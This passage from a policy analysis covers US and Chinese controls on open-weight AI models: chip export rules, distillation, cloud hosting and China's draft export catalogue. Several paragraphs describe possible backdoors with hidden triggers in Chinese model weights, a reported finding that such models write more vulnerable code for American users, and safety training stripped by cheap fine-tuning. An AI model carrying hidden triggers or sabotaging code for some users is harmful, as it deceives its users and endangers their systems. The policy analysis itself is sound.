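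Congress has restricted only the government's own purchases. Sharma notes that the defence bill of December 2025 gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove DeepSeek's models. The Pentagon's contractors are also barred from using DeepSeek. In a letter to the Commerce Secretary, Senator Tom Cotton (2026) proposed extending the restrictions to more Chinese models and to contractors across the government. Sharma also notes that a ban on downloads might be unlawful.

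In October the administration ordered federal civilian agencies to stop using AI products and services from Chinese companies. China's commerce ministry objected, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). The ministry's description does not make clear whether the order covers an American company's product that uses Chinese weights.

The White House had left open models out of its voluntary scheme for reviewing advanced AI before release. Under its text, the scheme cannot be interpreted as restricting open models after publication (Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026)). In August CEPA, a Washington think tank, judged that opponents of restriction seemed to be winning. Their lobbying was probably only part of the reason. President Xi was due in Washington in September, and analysts told Nikkei Asia (in a story carried by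 KrASIA) that neither government wanted to spoil the meeting.

### The arguments about security

Much of the dispute is about where a model runs. DeepSeek's chatbot sends users' questions to the company's servers, but a firm that runs the published weights in its own data centre keeps its data there. Kyle Miller of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Nikkei Asia that a model on the user's own machines "simply cannot" send data to Beijing. That slightly overstates the case, because a model working as an agent, with access to company files and the internet, could in principle send files out. The firm can prevent this by controlling the model's network connections, which it could not do with a service run from China.

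The startups' case for keeping access to the weights relies on this distinction. On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 companies including the investor Y Combinator, wrote to President Trump and other officials. According to HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, it asked for "continued access for U.S. builders to open models already available worldwide" and for targeted safeguards instead of a broad ban. A rule based on this distinction could restrict DeepSeek's app without restricting its weights.

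Anything a developer may have hidden in a model remains there when users run it locally. Cotton warns that Chinese weights may contain backdoors, and cites research by the contractor Booz Allen finding that Chinese models write more vulnerable code when the user is American. Jason Corso of the University of Michigan told Nikkei Asia that a backdoor is theoretically possible but that he knew of no documented case. A developer would have to plant triggers in the training data, and current models do not retain such triggers reliably.

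There is no known case of a backdoor in a Chinese open-weight model, but that is only modest reassurance, because ordinary tests might miss one with a well-hidden trigger. This risk is a good reason to keep Chinese models away from weapons software, where one planted flaw could be disastrous, but a much weaker reason to ban them from customer service.

Misuse by criminals is a more immediate danger. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint investigation of Chinese models. They cited an American developer's finding that Zhipu's newest open model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview had five months earlier. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars. The committees also described break-ins at several large South Korean banks, where the attacker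 reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

A ban on American business use would not have protected the banks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on 27 July that people who plan attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He would rather have governments test every sufficiently capable model before release, wherever it comes from, and accepts that China would have to take part.

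The House committees also compared Chinese models to Huawei's network equipment, which Congress is spending about $5 billion to replace. They argue that models are harder to trace and can take months to replace. But recent experience suggests that businesses can switch models for far less money. The legal technology company Harvey, which had built its product on closed American models, has released a new product based on Kimi K3, and could presumably switch back.

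### Who wanted restrictions

On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published a joint letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). The signatories argue that open models spread the benefits of AI and give customers more control, and that relying on a few closed models creates "single points of failure". They ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions. The letter does not mention China or any Chinese company, so a firm could sign it to protect American open models without being much concerned about restrictions on Chinese models such as Kimi.

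Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, asked whether the support was genuine. Many signatories had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open models run on. By late August Moonshot was discussing terms for hosting K3 with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, and wanted up to 30 per cent of the revenue. These commercial motives do not make the signatories' arguments wrong, but they do make the number of signatures poor evidence about security.

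Anthropic and OpenAI had the opposite commercial interest. The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reported that the two companies had pushed hardest for curbs, citing security. A source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading laboratories or their allies brought officials an idea for banning open models. David Sacks accused the laboratories with closed models of trying to eliminate their competition.

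The two companies' public positions are narrower. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban, and he called for chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory testing. Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Amodei agreed with much of it but disputed its claim that wide access helps defenders. He fears that in biology, an attacker with a capable model could quickly weaponise a virus, while producing and distributing a defence would take years.

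OpenAI later signed, though Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, has argued for government guidance that would make Chinese models riskier for companies to adopt. Such guidance could work almost as well as a ban. One of Axios's sources expected procurement rules, threats of listing and public pressure to slowly drive American companies away from Chinese models. A startup choosing a base model for the next three years might avoid Qwen simply because it does not know what the rules will be.

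### American products built on Chinese weights

For now, several well-known products use Chinese weights:

- Airbnb's customer service chatbot runs on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cotton.
- Cursor, a programming tool, has a coding agent based on a Kimi model. Large defence contractors use Cursor's tools, which is why Cotton finds this especially worrying.
- Thomson Reuters adapted Qwen into an in-house model for reviewing documents, a job it had previously given to Anthropic's Claude, as Nolan (2026), in *Chinese open-source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses*, reports.
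- Harvey's K3-based model did better than K3 itself, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks, according to the company's announcement. OpenAI is one of Harvey's investors.

It is hard to tell how common this is. Cotton cites an estimate that nearly 80 per cent of American startups build on Chinese models. Ramp, the payment-card company, found that in July only 6.1 per cent of businesses that spend money on AI paid for a platform that serves open models, up from 4.5 per cent in January. This figure omits firms that run models on their own machines and includes many that are not startups, but the gap is still hard to explain. Most American companies that pay for AI still buy it from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Chinese open-weight models seem to matter most to firms that build AI products for others.

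An airline that buys Harvey's software may not know or care that a Chinese company trained the underlying model. Companies therefore use models from across the boundary between an American and a Chinese bloc, even while the two governments threaten each other with sanctions. The hosting deals under discussion would tie the two sides more closely, because American cloud companies would share revenue with Moonshot and might let it audit usage. The US government could block such a contract far more easily than it could stop people from downloading a model.

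### Distillation of American models

American officials and companies say that American technology also flows to Chinese developers. OpenAI told the House China committee early in 2026 that DeepSeek had improperly used ChatGPT's answers to build an imitation without safeguards, according to The Edge Singapore. Anthropic and Google published similar findings, and Moonshot and MiniMax are also among the Chinese companies named in the American disclosures (Just Security).

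The American companies' terms of use forbid customers from training rival models on the answers they receive. The House committees write that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and networks of intermediaries to do so anyway. Amodei thinks this kind of training, called distillation, can bring Chinese models within a few months of the frontier but cannot take them past it.

In July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 and of training K3 on Nvidia servers that export controls should have prevented it from using. Moonshot had not responded when The Next Web reported the accusation. Distillation also has American defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, compared it to the way people learn from one another, and the industry letter calls it a standard technique that lawmakers should not confuse with theft.

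Fable 5 can have contributed only a limited amount to K3, because the public could use it for just three days in June and about two weeks in July before Moonshot announced K3. K3 is so large that most of its main training must have been finished by then. Moonshot would still have had time to collect Fable 5's answers for fine-tuning, and it could have distilled older Claude models for much longer. If Kratsios is right, Harvey's new product contains some of Anthropic's work, which came through Moonshot.

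Companies have done more than Congress to stop distillation. In April, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google began sharing information about it through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, according to a commentary from Fudan University. In October, Anthropic introduced a feature called preserved thinking, which restricts users' ability to edit the record of a conversation. Zhou explains that this makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning, which is more useful than a bare answer for training a student model. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models.

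The administration promised in April to share intelligence with companies and consider penalties. Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026) describes a House bill that would have the government identify offenders in China and Russia and consider blacklisting them. On 5 August, two senators from each party introduced a companion effort, the U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026* (2026), which went to the banking committee.

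Action against distillation would help a safety club more than a ban on American use of Chinese weights would. If such action slowed the improvement of Chinese models, every state would have a weaker alternative to joining, whereas a ban would leave that alternative as good as before for countries such as Malaysia and Uganda. But the club would also supply closed models to more countries, which would give distillers more places to open accounts. It would probably have to require members to check who buys access within their borders, which would be another burden of membership.

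### Does restriction move AI use out of sight?

Supporters of open models often warn that restrictions backfire. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that, in general, restricting access without offering a supervised alternative moves use to places with less oversight. He says people turn to unapproved tools, smuggled chips or providers outside Western regulation, and regulators see less than before.

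Gomes's evidence comes mostly from companies and smugglers. In one case, the US Justice Department broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025. At an assumed $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, compared with the 35,000 newer ones that the US government licensed G42 to buy. The case proves that chips get past export controls, but to show that the controls backfire, Gomes would also need to know how many chips they kept out.

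He also cites a Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69 per cent of whom suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. The survey did not compare workplaces with and without bans, so it cannot show that bans increased unsupervised use. Office workers using chatbots also have little in common with a ministry choosing a national model.

The cases already described partly support the thesis for states. Russian companies, cut off from American services, run Chinese models on Russian clouds where no Western regulator can see them. But Malaysia, Singapore and Uganda adopted Chinese weights while American AI was freely available to them, so restriction cannot have caused this. The June shutdown of Anthropic's models, the most sudden restriction so far, led to no clear rush to Chinese ones.

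A ban on Chinese weights inside the United States might have the opposite effect from the one Gomes predicts. Suhail Doshi, a founder in the Little Tech Association, complained, "We're all going to have to spend money on Anthropic." Anthropic can monitor its customers, so those startups would move to a service with more oversight. That fits Gomes's condition about alternatives, since American companies have good alternatives. A startup in a country with no affordable substitute would be more likely to ignore the ban or hide which model it used.

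Gomes would leave weights open and put the safeguards in chips. One design he favours, FlexHEG, would seal a second processor into each AI chip to check that the owner was following agreed rules. He proposes three to begin with:

1. The chip produces a signed record of any training run above a set size.
2. The most powerful models run only on approved installations, which prevents unauthorised copies.
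3. Each chip reports regularly that it is complying, and loses some of its abilities if it fails to.

Regional bodies such as the African Union could do the checking, so that poorer countries would not have to submit to American inspectors. Gomes also suggests that development banks subsidise the first chips for hospitals and schools.

Gomes himself cites research in which fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, for less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training. Rules about large training runs would not cover fine-tuning on that scale. Chips already in use would also lack the new safeguards for years, and Chinese manufacturers might never add them. Gomes acknowledges the problem of old chips and wants testing, legal liability and international oversight alongside the hardware.

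### Could a club forbid Chinese weights?

A club could write such a ban into its rules, but it could then ask less of its members in other ways. In the earlier formula, the ban raises C, the cost of membership, and leaves O unchanged, because a state that stays out can go on using Qwen. If a state would accept a total burden of 95 units and the ban alone accounted for 30, the club could ask for only 65 more. Singapore builds on both American and Chinese models as a hedge, and would have to give up the Chinese half while seeing American companies still use Qwen.

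Breaches would be hard to find. A user can download a model once, rename it and build it into another product, and the House committees concluded that much of the existing use in America is difficult to track. Smaller models fit on a laptop. Larger ones are a little easier to detect because they need more hardware, and a copy of K3 needs at least 18 data-centre chips. But Trager and colleagues would license only data centres with 1,000 or more chips, so a ministry could run K3 at a site that inspectors would have no reason to visit.

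An inspector who obtained a model's weights could usually identify its origin, because fine-tuning leaves most of the weights close to those of the base model. Outsiders without the weights have to rely on indirect evidence, such as the parameter counts that link Yandex's Alice model to Qwen. The club would also have to decide how much Chinese influence to allow. The UAE's K2-V2 has its own weights but was trained partly on text generated by Qwen, and inspecting the weights would not reliably reveal this.

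A narrower rule would be easier to enforce. Members could keep Chinese models out of sensitive government systems, as the United States has begun to do, and require suppliers to declare the base model of anything they sell to the government. Auditors could check a few hundred contracts, but not every laptop in a country. One group of the House committees' recommendations, headed "Know What Is Running", takes a similar approach.

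The club could also judge models by their behaviour rather than their nationality, as Amodei suggests. Once a Chinese model's weights were public, members could test it without China's permission and agree to use only versions that passed, with any extra safeguards the testers required. Uganda could then keep its Qwen-based translator and remain a member. Criminals would still use whatever models they liked, but the club would set safety conditions on the Chinese models its members run without forcing them to choose a side.

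## The November 2026 chip rule and the leverage left in computing power

In November 2026 the US government tried to limit Chinese AI companies through hardware, because chips, unlike model weights, cannot be copied. BIS, the export-control agency, announced a rule on 16 November that took effect three days later. The rule is meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the advanced American chips they cannot freely import.

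### What the rule requires

Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company based in China, even for its data centres in other countries, according to *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), 2026). But BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover supplying computing power over a network, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a briefing by the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian data centre could therefore buy Nvidia chips and rent them to a Chinese company. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a site in Johor owned by YTL, the group behind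 Malaysia's Ilmu models.

The new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips to get a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre anywhere in the world that supplies significant computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The bureau will judge applications case by case.

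After the chips have arrived, the owner of a data centre also needs a licence to take on a large Chinese customer. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show people on shopping sites and social media.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it works on. Nvidia's H200 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold equals about 760 H200s.

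The rule restricts training more tightly than inference. At the chip speed assumed earlier, 760 H200s would take about nine months to repeat the main training of Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized model from 2025. A Chinese company that stayed below the threshold could still fine-tune models or serve customers, but it could not train a competitor to Kimi K3 in a reasonable time. BIS adds together the capacity of data centres linked to work as a single system. Large training runs need such links, but serving separate users' requests does not, so a company might be able to spread inference over several unlinked sites that are each below the threshold.

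The rule separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. US-based companies are exempt if the exporter reports the shipment. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports that some of the chips in $12 billion of deals between Nvidia and the company Megaspeed may have ended up in China.

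BIS also formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Framework, which it had never enforced. Morrison Foerster notes that this removed the export classification for AI model weights. The US government has thus given up its only general control on closed models' weights while tightening its control of chips.

BIS warns that it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export-control system. Import restrictions are the kind of penalty that Nordhaus and Trager et al. recommended for their clubs. But BIS would use them to punish a country for helping Chinese companies get chips, so a country with no AI safety rules could avoid them.

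### Chip legislation in Congress

The rule may not last in its present form. BIS issued it before seeking public comments, which it is accepting until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster calls some of the agency's claims about the legal status of past rentals contestable. US policy has also both loosened and tightened within a year. In January, BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse to allow exports of chips such as the H200 to China and began considering them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes.

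A statute would be harder to reverse. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. By 3 December, Congress was also considering stricter chip controls in its annual defence bill, The Washington Sun reported. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China, welcomed the November rule as "an important step" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

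The vote suggests broad support for controlling rentals, but the president may want to keep the rule as something to trade. Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, expects the outcome to depend on talks with China before the two countries' trade truce ends on 10 January. China has leverage in those talks because it dominates rare earth supply. If Washington relaxed the rule in exchange for minerals, it could no longer offer Chinese companies the same access in exchange for safety commitments.

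### How much Chinese developers depend on rented chips

Garcia Herrero cites estimates from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that computing power rented abroad makes up 23 per cent of China's total in 2026 and could reach 32 per cent in 2027. About two-thirds of China's overseas rental demand is in Southeast Asia, so the region supplies roughly 15 per cent of the computing power that Chinese companies use. This computing power is probably worth more to developers than its share suggests, because it includes recent Nvidia chips that are hard to get in China.

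Moonshot expects to go a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told The Business Times. Z.ai has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American companies' improved safeguards against distillation, and said the chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

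These accounts are anonymous, and Moonshot's estimate assumes a complete cut-off, whereas the rule allows small rentals and the government may license larger ones. Still, the estimate fits how much China rents. Z.ai's delay suggests that the campaign against distillation had slowed Chinese developers before the chip rule took effect.

A slower pace of releases would affect every state that relies on Chinese weights. On Raschka's index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind the best closed model when its weights came out. Suppose Moonshot were the only publisher and each of its major releases again started two months behind.

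| Months between releases | Lag just after a release | Lag just before the next | Average lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 months | 8 months | 5 months |
| 12 | 2 months | 14 months | 8 months |

Doubling the interval between major releases would add three months to the average lag. Interim upgrades like K3.1 Pro and releases from other companies would reduce the lag. But if Moonshot had less computing power, each new model might also start further behind. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible lag at up to nine months.

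In the earlier formula, a longer lag lowers O, the value of doing without the club, so the club can ask for more. The effect is gradual because the weights already published remain just as useful.

Chip shortages may also push Chinese developers towards models that are easier for other countries to run. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says it matches models with 2 to 3 trillion. Its weights, stored at half a byte each, would take up 375 gigabytes and fit on five 80-gigabyte chips, compared with at least 18 for Kimi K3. If Z.ai is right about its performance, states could run a model of similar quality to K3 on a single ordinary server, which is too small for K3 itself.

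BIS could also use the licences to promote safety. It justifies the rule by the danger that China will use American chips for weapons, espionage and cyberattacks. It could offer Moonshot a licence for a large overseas cluster on condition that independent testers examine each model before Moonshot releases the weights and that Moonshot fix any problems they find. Neither Britain nor the United States could make Moonshot delay K3, but a company that expects to lose half its releases might accept a few weeks' delay for a licence. However, the Chinese government could forbid the deal, and American politicians would object to giving a Chinese laboratory any chips.

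### Which countries have chips

Chips are distributed extremely unevenly. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins (2024), cited by Gomes, found that only 39 countries hosted public cloud regions, the clusters of data centres from which cloud companies serve customers. Thirty of these countries had regions with graphics processors, the chips most used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 such regions, and all other countries had 52.

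Lehdonvirta and his co-authors call countries with chips suited to training the Compute North, those with chips suited mainly to inference the Compute South, and the rest Compute Deserts. Only 30 countries had the chips, so most of Africa's 54 countries must have been deserts. The count omits private data centres, such as those of universities and phone companies, and it is two years old. But a 2025 estimate by Epoch AI was similarly lopsided, with about three-quarters of the performance of the world's AI clusters in the United States, about 15 per cent in China and about a tenth everywhere else.

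A shortage of chips gives the United States leverage only where it controls the sale. Uganda is outside the groups of countries that need a licence, so its government could buy a server full of Nvidia chips without American approval if it had the money, electricity and staff. American officials therefore have no licence to withhold, but they could offer to pay for the server, and a grant might secure more cooperation from a poor country than a licence would.

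Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil are now in the opposite position. Before November, a Malaysian ministry could import a server to run Qwen without an American licence, but now it needs one unless an American company owns the machine. The same applies to Rio de Janeiro's city government, which published a Qwen-based model in June. These governments can still download any Chinese model, but Washington now has a say in how much new Nvidia hardware they can run it on.

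The rule had effects within days. According to Yicai Global's *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply*, an industry insider said Nvidia had told Dell and Supermicro that it would temporarily stop shipping servers to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Lenders delayed a loan extension for a company that has a data centre in Malaysia and many Chinese clients. The Business Times reported that Malaysia's government was preparing to alert data centres about firms on American blacklists.

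Malaysia and the United States announced their cooperation on a sovereign cloud on 18 November, between the rule's announcement and its start. There is no sign that the two were linked. But Malaysia is to keep possession of the cloud's equipment, so if it buys advanced chips for the project, it will probably need American licences for them. Washington could use those licences to impose conditions that are not in the published terms.

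Compliance would be expensive for the region. Garcia Herrero estimates that 32 per cent of working data-centre capacity in the four Southeast Asian countries has Chinese owners or tenants, and more than 45 per cent in Malaysia and Thailand. Many tenants are not publicly identified, and if all of them were Chinese, the regional figure would be 63 per cent. ByteDance has approval for a $24.8 billion project in Thailand. A government that turned away such customers would bear the cost before it had accepted any safety condition.

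Some of that capacity may find other users. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) reports that the price of renting an Nvidia B300 chip fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. Falling Chinese demand may have caused part of the drop. If so, the rule has made computing power slightly cheaper for every state that can still rent it.

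### How many civil servants one server could support

The harm from a refused licence would depend on what a government wants to do. T-Bank's demonstration of its 32-billion-parameter model supports about 20 simultaneous users on one Nvidia H100, so a server with eight of these chips could support about 160.

If each civil servant makes 20 requests in a working day, a fifth of them in the busiest hour, and each answer takes 20 seconds, each person needs 4 × 20 = 80 seconds of server time in that hour. The server provides 160 × 3,600 = 576,000 seconds, enough for 7,200 people. Requests tend to bunch together, so a careful planner would keep a quarter of the capacity spare and promise the service to 5,400 people.

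The table applies the same method to more demanding work. The costs are based on the earlier rate of $4 per chip-hour, or about $280,000 a year for the server, and exclude salaries. The agents run constantly, without peaks in demand, so the table includes no spare capacity for them.

| Use | Server time needed | People supported | Yearly rent per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 20 seconds per request | 5,400 | $52 |
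| Long reasoning | 2 minutes per request | 900 | $310 |
| An agent for each person | Non-stop | 160 | $1,750 |

A medium-sized ministry needs only one machine for translation, drafting and summaries, although a model as large as K3 would need several servers. A commercial service could probably serve more users per machine. A state with a million public employees could give them all short answers with about 1,500 chips.

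Running an agent non-stop for each of those employees would take 50,000 chips, more than Washington licensed G42 to buy in November 2025. Agents already do a growing share of office and programming work. As governments come to rely on agents, they will need far more chips, so chip suppliers will be able to ask for more in return, even if every model is free.

### Cloud hosts and safety terms

A government without chips can use a Chinese model on someone else's machines. Russian clouds already offer Qwen and DeepSeek, and Microsoft, Amazon and Google have discussed hosting K3. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have opened cloud regions with AI services in Thailand, according to Yicai Global.

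Any of these hosts could restore much of the control a developer gives up by publishing weights. A host can screen requests for help with cyberattacks, keep records, and close the accounts of customers who break its rules. If a researcher found a way past K3's safeguards, a host could block it for all its customers at once, as Anthropic did for Fable 5.

A host's power to enforce safety terms depends on the size of the model. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, so few customers could leave a strict host and run the model themselves. Users of a model with 32 billion parameters could do so easily, because it fits on one chip. Even K3's users could move to a host with looser rules, so safety terms would work well only if most large hosts adopted them.

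The chip supply could help to bring that about, because most hosts need Nvidia's products. In November, Nvidia reportedly told foreign cloud providers to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*). A supplier that can limit a host's customers by nationality could also require the host to screen them for misuse. BIS similarly expects data centres to investigate who owns their customers.

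BIS's published summary contains no restriction on hosting Chinese models as such. BIS requires a licence for computing power supplied "to or for" a Chinese company, so a Malaysian firm that runs K3 for Malaysian hospitals would seem to be outside this part of the rule. If the firm's contract gave Moonshot a share of the revenue, it might be unclear whom the computing was for. If Moonshot rented a large overseas cluster to serve its customers, the cluster's owner would clearly need a licence. The rule could therefore move foreign users of Kimi from Moonshot's rented machines to independent hosts, which American officials would find easier to influence, or to servers inside China, which they could not influence.

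The exemption for American companies in the five listed countries will probably increase their share of hosting there. Washington could then set safety terms through a few firms under its jurisdiction. But those firms' customers would remember the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June. A government that moved its copy of Qwen to an American cloud would still have the weights after a similar order, but it might have nowhere to run them.

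### Huawei as an alternative supplier

Huawei makes the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. TechNode reported in December that, according to DeepSeek, Huawei's Ascend 950 chips already handle substantial live traffic for DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash model. DeepSeek also published the software it uses to run models on Ascend chips. A foreign government with Huawei servers could therefore start from code that works for a large commercial service instead of adapting programs written for Nvidia.

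Quantity is a bigger problem. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, 2026) estimates that Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has only about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

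Each Chinese chip is also less powerful. Garcia Herrero estimates that the Ascend 950DT and a rival Chinese chip, Cambricon's Siyuan 590, perform 55 to 75 per cent below Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022. Chinese AI companies must compete with phone and car makers for the limited capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer.

Critics argue that export controls drive customers to Huawei. David Sacks drew that lesson from Malaysia's announcement in May 2025, and the November rule gives data centres in five countries a new reason to look for other suppliers. Chen Jingwei, a data-centre expert, told Yicai Global that he expected operators in Southeast Asia either to find customers outside China or to adopt other chips, including Chinese ones. If many of them chose Huawei, American chipmakers would lose sales, Washington would lose the power to set conditions on those sales, and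 Huawei would earn money to improve its products.

For now Huawei cannot supply enough chips for a boom on the scale of Southeast Asia's. Chen himself thinks Chinese chips "still need time to mature". The rule also increases demand for Chinese chips at home, because companies that lose rented Nvidia chips must replace them. An industry insider told Yicai Global that Chinese internet companies would fill new data centres with domestic servers next year, even if that meant slower work and lower returns. If Huawei exported Ascend chips, it would have fewer to supply to companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

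This reply is much weaker for small orders. By Garcia Herrero's comparison, 18 to 32 Ascend 950DT chips would match the eight H100s that could serve 5,400 civil servants. This estimate is rough because inference speed depends on memory as well as raw calculation. But even ten such installations for each of 50 governments would take only 9,000 to 16,000 chips. The Chinese government could probably arrange that supply if it thought the diplomatic benefit was worth a short delay for its own developers. The governments receiving the chips would then have both chips and models from China, and would depend on Huawei for repairs and replacements.

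So Huawei may soon be an alternative for ministries that want a translation or drafting tool, and much later for states that want a computing industry. The insider also expects the new domestic demand to speed up China's production of AI chips and servers. A safety condition in a 2027 licence for a large Malaysian data centre would apply to a buyer with few other suppliers, but by 2030 the same buyer might be able to order from Huawei.

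## China's draft export controls and its AI organization in Shanghai

A state that refuses American conditions can fall back on Chinese open-weight models only as long as Chinese companies keep publishing them. In October 2026 the Chinese government proposed rules that would give it a say over which new models are exported. Some Chinese developers have also begun attaching commercial terms to their weights or keeping their best models closed.

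### The October 2026 draft

China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. It tends to add technologies in which it has already succeeded. In 2025 the government added several methods of making lithium-ion batteries. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) takes this as a sign of confidence that China leads the world in these methods. In 2020 the government added recommendation algorithms, which gave it a say in any sale of TikTok.

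On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's export control catalogue. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited from export and 26 restricted. The public could comment until 15 November, and the terms remain provisional until the ministries adopt a final catalogue.

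| Technology or form of access | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law | Banned |
| Agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work | Banned |
| AI that generates malicious code | Banned |
| Models trained on "important data", whatever their size | Restricted |
| Very large or very capable models | Restricted |
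| Agents above a set level of performance | Restricted |
| AI that helps find software vulnerabilities | Restricted |
| Technology already public through open-source releases or papers | Exempt |
| Use through an app, a website or a connection to the developer's servers | Exempt |

The entries on malicious code and vulnerabilities come from EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). Most of the others come from a post by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) summarises the post.

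The exemption for public technology protects models that are already published, such as Kimi K3. It does less for unreleased models, which are not yet public. The commerce ministry promises easier treatment for new open-source exports, and this could include automatic licences. A developer with an automatic licence would still have to tell the government what it is about to release, and officials could later end automatic licensing for some models.

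From 16 October, before the catalogue was final, new rules required exporters to register any transfer of a listed technology to a foreign owner and any licence to use one abroad, even for exports already under way, according to Yicai Global. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them overseas, according to Yuyuan Tantian. If so, officials treat publishing weights as requiring registration, but can process it within a week.

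The account is close to the government, and neither company had confirmed its story when Stan wrote, so the releases are better evidence. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 around the time of the draft. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro in early November, when registration was already compulsory, although the model is well over the draft's size limit. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear it could shut off the outflow of open models but was not doing so.

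### Which models the thresholds cover

China's draft export controls would restrict a large model if its training used more than 10^26 operations, it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or its capability ranked in the global top ten (Stan). *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) names Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max as models above the parameter limit.

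The first threshold is the same as the one in the American Diffusion Framework, and it would probably miss K3. By the usual rule of thumb, a model with K3's 104 billion active parameters reaches 10^26 operations only after training on

10^26 ÷ (6 × 104 × 10^9) ≈ 160 trillion tokens.

Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens to train Qwen3-32B. A mixture-of-experts model can therefore be very large and capable while its training stays far below the training limit. K3 exceeds the parameter limit, but a developer could avoid it by building a smaller model of similar ability, as Z.ai says it has done with GLM-5.4.

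The test of capability is harder to avoid, and its effect depends on how good other countries' models are. No Chinese model would meet the test if American companies released ten better ones, but several would if Chinese developers caught up. The control would apply most strictly when Chinese weights were most useful as a substitute for American models. Officials would also have to choose a ranking, because a model can be in the top ten for programming but not for science.

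The draft's thresholds would not affect most of the national models described earlier. The base model that Singapore, Uganda and T-Bank adapted has 32 billion parameters, and the draft also excludes "lightweight on-device deployment". The thresholds matter to a government that hopes to keep a near-frontier model in reserve, but are unlikely to affect one that wants a translator.

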